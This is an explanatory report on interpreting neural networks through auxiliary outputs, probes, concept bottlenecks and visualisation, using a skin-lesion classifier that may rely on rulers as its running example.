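# Inferring what neural networks have learned from extra outputs, deconvolution, DeepDream and related visualisations

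## What can an output or a picture tell us about a network?

An artificial neural network is a program controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and nobody specifies what each one is for. A network that sorts photographs of skin into cancerous and harmless therefore gives a verdict without reasons. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network has learned. One family of methods adds an extra output to the network and trains that output to predict some property other than the verdict. Another turns the network's internal activity into pictures, either by projecting the activity back onto an existing image or by generating a new image that produces as much of it as possible. Researchers developed both families mainly with convolutional networks, which are designed for images and apply the same small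 pattern detector at every position.

### One image through a small classifier

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a network for handwritten digits that is small enough to follow by hand. It has two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 channels, each followed by max-pooling, and then two fully connected layers with 256 and 10 outputs. Suppose the last layer instead has only two outputs, benign and malignant, and the input is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale photograph of a mole with a ruler beside it. Clinical systems take much larger colour images, but the steps are the same.

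The network receives the photograph as 784 brightness values. A layer is one stage of calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. The first layer slides a filter, a 5 by 5 grid of weights, across the photograph. At each position it multiplies the 25 weights by the 25 pixel values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark line beside a bright one.

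The filter fits inside the photograph at 24 by 24 positions, so it produces 576 sums. Each sum belongs to one neuron, and the 576 neurons that share the filter make up a channel. With 20 filters, the layer has 20 channels and 11,520 neurons. "Unit" can mean either a neuron or a channel, and a unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. For a channel, researchers usually average the activations of all its neurons.

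Next comes the ReLU (rectified linear unit, which despite its name is an operation). It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

The network then replaces negative sums with 0, so −1.1 becomes 0, while 2.3 stays 2.3. Without a nonlinear step like this between them, consecutive layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. Max pooling then splits each channel into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, so a block containing 0, 2.3, 0.4 and 1.1 becomes 2.3. This shrinks the channel to 12 by 12. The smaller channel still shows that the pattern occurred somewhere in a block, but not exactly where.

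The second convolutional layer processes the output of the first in the same way. Its filters span all 20 channels, so they can respond to combinations, such as the row of short parallel lines formed by a ruler's tick marks. After another ReLU and pooling step, 50 channels of 4 by 4 remain, or 800 numbers. Each neuron in the fully connected layers takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the previous layer. The first of these layers produces 256 activations. The pattern of activations in a layer is the network's representation of the photograph at that stage.

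The last layer gives two logits, the raw scores for the two classes. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If the logits are 1.0 for benign and 3.0 for malignant, the probability of malignant is $e^{3}/(e^{1}+e^{3})$, about 0.88. Rieger and colleagues write the whole calculation as a chain:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{SoftMax}(g_L(g_{L-1}(\dots g_2(g_1(x)))))$$

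Here $x$ is the image and each $g_i$ is the operation of one layer. The methods in this report all depend on this structure, because anyone with access to the network can stop the computation after any $g_i$ and inspect its output.

### Changing the weights and changing the image

This small network has about 231,000 weights, counting the added constants. They start out random. For each labelled photograph, a loss $L$ measures how far the network's probabilities lie from the right answer. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight $w$ a small step $\eta$ against its gradient, over and over, across thousands of photographs:

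$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Once training is over, researchers can run the same calculus with the roles exchanged. They fix the weights and compute a gradient for the pixels: how much would the activation $a$ of some chosen unit change if this pixel $p$ were a little brighter? A picture of such gradients for one of the network's outputs is a saliency map. To go further, they can change the image itself, moving each pixel in the direction that raises the activation:

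$$p \leftarrow p+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial p}$$

Repeating that step many times is activation maximisation. The online textbook chapter *Learned Features* states the goal as a search for the image that makes one neuron most active:

$$img^{*}=\arg\max_{img} h_{n,i,j,z}(img)$$

where $h$ is the activation of the neuron at position $(i,j)$ in channel $z$ of layer $n$. For a whole channel, one sums $h$ over all positions. The network is exactly the same afterwards as before, and only the image has changed.

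### Extra answers, projections and invented images

An extra output can show whether a network's representation can be used to answer another question. In the skin example, a researcher could attach a small module, called a head, to the 256 activations and train it to predict whether the photograph contains a ruler. If the head is trained together with the rest of the network, as an auxiliary output, its gradients also update the shared layers and help shape the representation it reads from. A probe is a small model trained afterwards on the frozen network, so it leaves the representation unchanged.

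Backward projection is a method for finding which part of a given photograph activated a given unit. The classic tool is the deconvnet, a reversed copy of the network that maps a chosen activation back to the pixels. The result applies only to that photograph.

Synthesis looks for the input that would activate the unit most, either without a photograph or, as in DeepDream, using one only as a starting point. Searching a collection of real images for those with the highest activation takes less computation. *Learned Features* gives the standard objection to this alternative. If the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, nobody can tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the combination. An image built up from random noise does not inherit the tendency of certain objects to appear together in photographs, but it needs constraints to be recognisable.

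In the 1990s, researchers were training multitask networks, which have several outputs on shared layers. Activation maximisation dates from 2009, deconvolution from 2013 and DeepDream from 2015.

### Decodable, preferred, used

Three different statements about rulers might be true of the invented skin classifier. A ruler is *decodable* if a probe can tell from the 256 activations whether one is in the photograph. It is *preferred* by a channel in the second convolutional layer if that channel becomes active when a ruler is present. It is *used* if the diagnosis changes when the ruler is added or removed. People readily infer the third statement from either of the first two. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the same mistake through the history of neuroscience and argues that the information a system represents, the selectivity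 of its units and their causal contribution each need separate evidence.

The example is close to real life. In a widely used collection of skin-lesion images, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or similar measure in about 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, though they call the count very rough. The rates differ because doctors often want to show the size of a lesion they have diagnosed as cancer. If these figures are right, the reported class sizes imply that about 23% of the images with a ruler show cancer, compared with about 11% of all images. A network could well learn to use a cue that strong.

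To show that the ruler is decodable, a researcher would report that a probe detects rulers well above chance on photographs not used to fit it. But if most rulers in those photographs lie beside melanomas, the probe can score well by detecting signs of melanoma instead, a risk that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes for probes in general. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this risk with a skin-cancer network whose training images did not contain a certain artefact, an artificially inserted microscope lens. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across sets of test images, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens also rose, to as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts scored, although the network could not have learned to rely on the lens. The obvious precaution is to test the ruler probe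 on photographs where rulers are equally common beside benign and malignant lesions.

Even a clean result would be modest, because the ruler can already be decoded from the raw pixels. Rane and colleagues compared the network trained without the lens with one trained on a set in which 40% of the melanoma images contained it. They measured how much of each layer's variation each concept explained. By this measure, the early layers of both networks encoded the lens. The network trained without it filtered it out over the last few layers, while in the other network it continued to explain a large share of the variation through to the logits. Information can also persist when the task doesn't require it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found such unneeded linguistic properties encoded in sentence representations.

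The evidence that a channel prefers rulers is high activation on photographs with a ruler and low activation on photographs without one, including those that share the ruler's incidental features. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven artefacts by hand in two skin-lesion collections: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. Photographs with hair or ink but no ruler would make good controls, because a channel that responds to any thin dark line will respond to them as well as to rulers. A synthesised image full of tick marks would also support the claim that the channel prefers rulers.

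If a channel responds to rulers and little else, the presence of a ruler can be decoded from that channel's activation alone. But a ruler can also be decodable when no unit responds to rulers in particular, because the information can be spread over many units. Hu and colleagues cite a case in which experimenters could still decode the details of a task from prefrontal activity in the brain after excluding the individually selective neurons. They also cite mixed evidence on whether selective units matter to a network's output. In some studies, selectivity predicted a unit's importance poorly, while in others, manipulating an interpretable unit changed the network's output.

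To show that the diagnosis uses the ruler, we need to change the ruler, keep the rest of the image the same and see whether the output changes. A heatmap meant to show which regions mattered to the classifier is weaker evidence. Rieger and colleagues relied on such heatmaps when they concluded that their networks exploited rulers. But *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing skin conditions, reports that its heatmap method consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of the image, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. A bright ruler in a heatmap may therefore reflect the classifier, the heatmap method or both.

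Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran the intervention on a commercial melanoma classifier by digitally adding scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the classifier labelled 87.9% of the moles harmless. With four of the six bars, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%, so in the worst case the classifier flagged every harmless mole as cancer. Its detection of melanomas did not change significantly. The other two bars caused no such drop, so the effect depends on the particular bar. Because the lesions were the same throughout, this is strong evidence that the classifier uses the scale bars.

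Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, deliberately created the dependence by skewing the training images so that rulers were correlated with malignancy. They measured the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The AUC was 0.999 on plain images and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers pasted in. They then trained versions with an auxiliary head that predicted the ruler, and used the head's errors to train the shared layers to discard ruler information. The best version reached an AUC of 0.958 on the ruler images.

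Pasting rulers into photographs does not show where in the network the dependence lies. To test the ruler channel, a researcher could set its activation to zero, or replace it with its value from a photograph of the same lesion without the ruler (activation patching), and watch the malignant logit. If the logit falls, the diagnosis depends on that channel. If the logit does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because the ruler may act through other channels, and Hu and colleagues note that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a removed component.

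Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probes and patching to the same network and got opposite results. The network was a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. It cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the token of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that token with one from an image with a different count no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count much less well from the same kind of token, but the replacement changed the answer from one to two. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a token is irrelevant. The study used one network, synthetic images and 20 pairs of pictures, which is enough to show that a network can ignore information a probe reads easily and use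 information a probe reads poorly, but too little to tell how often either happens.

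## What do extra outputs trained with the network reveal?

Multitask training means training one network to make several predictions at once. In the invented skin classifier, the diagnosis head and the ruler head would both take the 256 activations as input, and all the layers up to that point would be shared.

Each head has its own loss, and the training procedure adds the losses together, using a weight $\lambda_k$ that the researcher chooses for each auxiliary output:

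$$L=L_{\text{main}}+\sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

The weights inside the ruler head affect only the ruler loss, so they receive a gradient from that loss alone. A weight $w$ in the shared layers affects every answer, and its gradient is a sum over all the heads:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial w}+\sum_k \lambda_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w}$$

Suppose that for one shared weight the diagnosis contributes a gradient of 0.2 and the ruler head contributes −0.5. Training moves against the gradient, so the weight would fall if the network were trained on the diagnosis alone. With $\lambda=1$ the sum is −0.3 and the weight rises instead. With $\lambda=0.1$ the sum is 0.15 and the weight falls, but more slowly than with the diagnosis alone.

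### Caruana's experiments

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) attributes the benefits of extra outputs to this summing of gradients. If two tasks need the same intermediate feature, the shared layer gets two training signals for it. A feature may also be easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. The network can then learn it from the first task and use it for the second, which Caruana calls eavesdropping.

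Caruana's medical example shows why someone would train an output that nobody intends to read. Doctors treating pneumonia have to decide which patients to admit to hospital, but some of the most informative laboratory tests are usually done only after admission. Caruana had a database of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, with 30 basic measurements, such as age and pulse, and 35 laboratory results. The laboratory results could not be inputs, because future patients would not have them when doctors had to decide, so he used them as extra outputs.

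The main output ranked patients by risk, and Caruana measured its error by counting the deaths among those ranked safest. Among the safest 30%, the death rate was 2.10% for networks trained only to rank risk and 1.97% for networks also trained to predict the laboratory results. Across five cut-offs, from the safest 10% to the safest 50%, the extra outputs reduced this error by about 6 to 12%. With ten runs of each kind of network, only the differences at the three largest cut-offs were statistically significant.

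The laboratory heads did not have to be accurate to help. Caruana's earlier *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* describes a medical problem of the same kind, in which the expensive tests could not be predicted very well from the cheap ones but still helped as outputs. The pneumonia result therefore shows that the extra labels improved the risk ranking, but not that laboratory values were decodable from the shared layer or that the ranking used them.

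Extra outputs could also help for less interesting reasons, such as adding random noise to the gradients. Caruana checked this by shuffling the extra labels among the training cases, so that each patient kept their own measurements but received another patient's laboratory results. Networks trained with shuffled labels did about as well as networks trained on a single task, both on the pneumonia problem and on two others involving roads and doors, so the benefit had come from the link between the extra labels and the cases they described.

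Caruana also examined which tasks shared hidden units in a network. He invented 120 functions of six variables, all of the form "if A is above one half, then B, else C", each with a different choice of variables for A, B and C. He trained one network with 64 hidden units and 120 outputs, and measured how sensitive each output was to each hidden unit. Functions with more variables in common tended to depend on the same units, especially if they had the same variable in the "if" part. Functions with no variables in common showed a slight tendency to depend on different units.

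This is the closest of Caruana's results to a claim about use, because it measures how an output responds to changes in a unit. But it does not identify what any unit represents, and Caruana draws the conclusion only for these invented functions.

Caruana and de Sa, in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, constructed a case in which a feature is more useful as an output than as an input. The network has to compute $F_1$, and the extra feature is $F_2$:

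$$F_1=\sigma(A+B),\qquad F_2=\sigma(A-B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$A$ and $B$ are random numbers between −5 and 5. The network receives each as a ten-digit binary code, which it must learn to decode from only 50 training examples. $F_2$ is of little help as an extra input, because $A-B$ is uncorrelated with $A+B$. Over 50 trials, the average error was 0.0648 without $F_2$, 0.0647 with $F_2$ as an extra input, and 0.0631 with $F_2$ as an extra output. The improvement from the extra output is small but statistically significant. Computing $F_2$ also requires decoding $A$ and $B$, so the gradient from the extra output improves the decoding that the main output needs.

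The same example shows that an accurate extra head implies little about the main answer. The inputs $A=1,B=3$ and $A=3,B=1$ have the same correct main answer, $F_1$, but $F_2$ is about 0.12 for one and 0.88 for the other. An extra head can learn to tell them apart, and training it can still improve the main answer.

Caruana and de Sa then added noise to features that were useful as inputs. With enough noise, using these features as inputs made the network perform worse than leaving them out, because its answer depended on them and so picked up their noise. Using them as outputs did not have this effect. This helps to explain why, in the pneumonia work, using the real laboratory results as outputs was more effective than using noisy predictions of them as inputs.

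Extra outputs do not always help. Caruana added a second risk output, trained with a different loss, to the pneumonia network. Errors fell among the safest 10 to 30% of patients but rose slightly, though not significantly, at the two larger cut-offs. He advised testing multitask training separately on each problem.

### Age, sex and heart risk from the retina

Researchers can also train outputs to find out whether a kind of image contains particular information. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on photographs from 12,026 other patients in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic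 eye disease.

The table gives the UK Biobank results. For numerical properties, the comparison is the average error from guessing the mean for everyone. For sex and smoking, it is chance (an AUC of 0.50), and for cardiac events, it is SCORE, a European risk calculator. The last column gives the share of heat maps in which ophthalmologists agreed that the blood vessels were highlighted.

| Prediction | Result | Comparison | Vessels highlighted |
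|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.26 years average error | 7.06 | 95% |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 | 71% |
| Current smoker | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 | 91% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg average error | 14.57 | 98% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg average error | 7.83 | 29% |
| Body mass index | 3.29 average error | 3.62 | 1% |
| Major cardiac event within five years | AUC 0.70 | 0.72 | – |

The network predicted age and sex well, including in the EyePACS patients, where the average error was 3.42 years for age and the AUC was 0.97 for sex. Its estimate of body mass index was barely better than guessing the mean. The cardiac result is uncertain, because only 105 of the test patients had an event, and the 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.65 to 0.74.

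Poplin and colleagues trained one model to predict sex and smoking and another to predict the numerical properties, to keep the losses on similar scales. They trained a third for cardiac events, and they also averaged the results of ten networks trained on the same data. Some of these predictions therefore shared layers, but no single set of layers produced them all.

The heat maps came from another set of networks, one for each prediction, which were smaller and less accurate. They used soft attention, learning how much weight to give each region of the image. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each prediction, without knowing which prediction a map belonged to. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases. For diastolic pressure and body mass index, nearly all the maps showed nothing specific.

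The study shows that age and sex can be predicted from retinal photographs, which ophthalmologists had not thought contained this information. But the networks were trained to predict age and sex, so their success does not show whether a network trained only to detect diabetic eye disease would encode either. The heat maps suggest where the small networks found their information, but are weak evidence about what the large networks used. A direct test would be to alter the vessels in a photograph and see whether the predicted age changed.

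We also don't know whether the cardiac model relied on age. Age alone predicts cardiac events with an AUC of 0.66. Age, blood pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking together reach 0.72, and adding the network's prediction raises this to 0.73. We would expect these results if the network had mostly recovered familiar risk factors from the image, but the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out that it found something new. One could test its dependence on age by checking whether it still predicts cardiac events among patients of the same age.

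### What would the network have learned without the head?

Suppose the ruler head on the skin classifier is right 98% of the time. Some of that accuracy may exist only because the ruler loss pushed the shared layers to represent rulers throughout training. The result therefore doesn't show that a network trained only to diagnose moles would also learn about rulers.

In Caruana's simulated road-following task, networks that learned only to steer often ignored lane markings, which take up little of the image and are sometimes missing. Adding an output for the position of the markings forces the network to represent them, as far as it can learn to. Someone who inspected only the network with the extra output could easily conclude that learning to steer produces a representation of lane markings.

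In another experiment, Caruana built two artificial tasks with known solutions. Networks trained only on the first task found solutions A and B equally often, and networks trained only on the second found A and C equally often. Networks trained on both usually found A for both tasks, although they had enough hidden units to solve the tasks separately. Caruana then changed the first task so that networks trained on it alone always found B. Networks trained on both tasks now usually found C for the second task, although networks trained on that task alone found A and C equally often. An extra head can therefore change which solution the network finds for its main task. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei relied on this effect when they used a ruler head to remove ruler information from a skin classifier.

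The most direct control is to train the same network without the ruler head, then fit a probe to the frozen network. Networks that start from different random weights rarely end up identical, so the comparison needs several runs of each kind. If probes detect rulers equally well in both sets, the diagnosis task was enough to make rulers decodable. If they detect rulers only in the networks that had a ruler head, training with the head either added the information or kept it from being lost.

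It is also possible to keep the head during training and block its gradient. The training procedure still updates the weights inside the head, but it sets the head's contribution to the shared layers to zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial w}$$

The shared layers then learn what they would have learned without the head. The head works like a probe fitted while the network is still changing, so a researcher can use it to see when a property becomes decodable.

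Neither control shows that the diagnosis uses the ruler. Caruana points out that hidden units can have little effect on a task if its connections to them are small, so the diagnosis head may give almost no weight to the activations that the ruler head uses. Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the ruler requires changing the photograph or the shared activations. Changing the ruler head's output would leave the malignant logit the same, because that output does not feed into the diagnosis. A change to the activations that removes the ruler may also remove other information.

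### Making the answer depend on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model gets around this problem by putting the extra outputs between the image and the final answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as

$$\hat{y}=f(\hat{c}),\qquad \hat{c}=g(x)$$

Here $g$ turns the image $x$ into predictions $\hat{c}$ for a list of named concepts, and $f$ computes the final answer $\hat{y}$ from those predictions alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. Almost any network can be converted to this form by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept's label.

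Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such a model. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels, and $g$ separately learns to predict those labels. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, including their errors. In joint training, both parts learn together from the weighted sum of losses used in multitask training, so the error in the final answer also changes the concept predictions.

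The models were tested on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not make knee grading less accurate. On a grading scale from 0 to 3, the joint model had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Bird identification was less accurate with the bottleneck. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs and the independent model 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. An ordinary multitask network, which learned the attributes as auxiliary outputs without a bottleneck, did best, with 16.2%.

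As a control, Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the final answer alone, without concept training, and fitted linear probes to its layers. The probes got 9.3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. For the knee concepts, the best probe had an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Concept training evidently made the named concepts much easier to read from the network. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because a linear probe may miss information that the ordinary network encodes in a more complicated form.

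A bottleneck also lets people correct the model by hand. If the model detects a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as a flaw in the image, she can replace the concept value, and $f$ recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. If the grade changes after a correction, it depends on the model's predicted value for that concept, but this does not show that bone spurs cause arthritis.

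Corrections do not always help. In a joint model trained with very little weight on the concept loss, substituting the true values made the grades slightly worse. That model's concept outputs did not match the concepts well, and $f$ had adapted to the mismatch.

### When concept outputs carry other information

A concept output is usually a number with many possible values, while the concept is often just yes or no. For example, any positive logit from an output for black wings might mean yes. The network could produce 2.1 for one black-winged species and 2.6 for another, and $f$ could learn to tell the two species apart by that difference. The output would still predict wing colour perfectly. Researchers call this leakage, and joint training encourages it because any extra information that helps the final answer also lowers the total loss.

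*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used interpretability methods to trace concept outputs back to the input, and reported that the outputs did not correspond to anything meaningful there. But tracing methods can also mislead, as the ruler heatmaps showed, so a measurement that does not rely on them is more convincing.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, provide one. They withheld some known properties $N$ of each image from the list of concepts $C$. They then trained one classifier to predict $N$ from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's concept layer $Z$. If the second classifier does better, the layer contains information about $N$ that the concepts do not account for. Their measure expresses the gain as a share of the original uncertainty about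 $N$:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{I(N;Z\mid C)}{H(N)}$$

$H(N)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $I(N;Z\mid C)$ is the part that $Z$ removes once the concepts are known. The table shows the average for withheld properties relevant to the task, followed by accuracy on the task. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of objects that vary in a few known ways, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and CUB and AwA2 contain images of birds and other animals. The "minimal" model applies Almudévar and colleagues' proposed remedy at its strongest setting.

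| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary network | Leakage: concept bottleneck | Leakage: minimal | Accuracy: concept bottleneck | Accuracy: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

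On the three sets of photographs, the standard bottleneck removed almost none of the extra information that an ordinary network carried. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the models had to identify an object's shape from concepts that described other properties. The standard bottleneck models were almost always right, so information about shape must have passed through outputs named for other properties. This accuracy is more telling than the leakage score because it shows that the final answer uses the unnamed information, not just that the information can be decoded from the concept layer.

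The minimal model adds a penalty that pulls each concept output towards a fixed target, which for a yes-or-no concept is 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. All images with the same label should then produce nearly the same value, leaving little room for other information. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the strongest penalty removed the measured leakage, and accuracy fell sharply to roughly what the named concepts could support. On CIFAR-10, it removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied images.

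Information can leak even when the leakage score is low. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but the model identified the shape every time. The score covered floor and wall colour but not the leaked information about shape. It is therefore worth checking whether a model is more accurate than its concepts could plausibly allow.

Other remedies restrict what the final head receives. A hard bottleneck passes on only yes-or-no predictions. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes variants that also model how concepts depend on one another, either by predicting them in sequence or by modelling their correlations with a multivariate normal distribution. Both variants scored only 24.2% on MPI3D in tests by Almudévar and colleagues, which suggests that the final head could no longer use the leaked shape. Their concept layers still had leakage scores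 of 28.2% and 24.3%, so the withheld information could still be decoded at a stage before the restriction.

Leakage also undermines correction by hand. When a user replaces a concept value, the new value also erases any extra information the old one carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in a standard bottleneck could increase the error, even though every correction was accurate. Minimal models with a weak or moderate penalty improved most from corrections, except on AwA2, where there was little leakage and all the methods performed about equally well.

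## What do outputs fitted after training reveal?

An extra head can change what a network learns, so researchers use a probe to examine a finished network instead. To find out whether the invented skin classifier encodes rulers, they would freeze its weights, run a few thousand labelled photographs through it and save the 256 activations for each one. They would then train the probe, a small classifier, to predict from those activations whether a photograph contains a ruler, and measure its accuracy on held-out photographs.

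The simplest choice is a linear probe:

$$f_k(h_k)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k+b)$$

Here $h_k$ is the list of activations in layer $k$, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constants. With 256 activations and two possible answers, the probe has only 514 numbers to learn. It can add up evidence from many units, but it cannot detect, for instance, that exactly one of two units is active. If a linear probe accurately predicts a property from a layer's activations, the layer encodes that property in a fairly simple form.

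In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained probes at points along ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to predict the same classes. The probes' error was 99% on the input, 94% after the first of 16 blocks of layers and 31% after the last.

Some of that improvement may have come from later layers having more channels. Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to one number, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each, so the number of channels cannot explain all of the improvement.

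The later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the earlier ones, because the network computes them from the earlier ones. The falling error means the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract, so probe accuracy measures how accessible a property is.

Probes can also predict labels from outside the network's own task. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which introduced deconvolution as a way to inspect trained classifiers. They took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and fitted linear classifiers to its layers using two other collections.

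| Layer | Caltech-101 accuracy | Caltech-256 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

A network of the same design trained from scratch on Caltech-101 reached only 46.5%. The ImageNet network had evidently learned features useful for other categories, and the later layers made them easier to use.

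Layer-by-layer probes can also reveal faults. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut past the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

A high score does not always reflect training. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers, even though its weights were random. A researcher who finds that a property is decodable should therefore also probe an untrained copy of the network.

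### Has the probe learned the property itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy depends on what it learns as well as on what the network encodes. If a layer preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this problem.

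They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. The real task was to predict the word's part of speech from those numbers, using 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

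$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their probes had almost identical accuracies on the real task but very different selectivities:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

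A probe that can memorise 93% of random tags could have memorised much of the real task too. Making the probe's hidden layer smaller reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on random labels, while another scores 95% and 70%. Their selectivities are 5 and 25 percentage points. The second probe is better evidence that the network encodes the property, despite its lower accuracy on the real task, because it is much worse at learning random labels.

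Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which would explain the higher accuracy even if that layer doesn't represent grammar better.

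*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has only one tag in a control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A probe might be poor at memorising and still good at learning grammar from examples.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting a language model scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although a different test had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. This accuracy may also depend on how easily the representation reveals which word it belongs to.

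Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label $y_i$ a probability $p(y_i\mid x_i)$, sending all the labels takes

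$$L=-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits. A label with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 45 costs about 5.5. In the online version of the method, Alice and Bob start without a trained probe. They train one on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next batch, and repeat. A pattern that the probe can learn from a few examples therefore gives a short code.

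On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random tags. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for random tags. On the word representations below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code.

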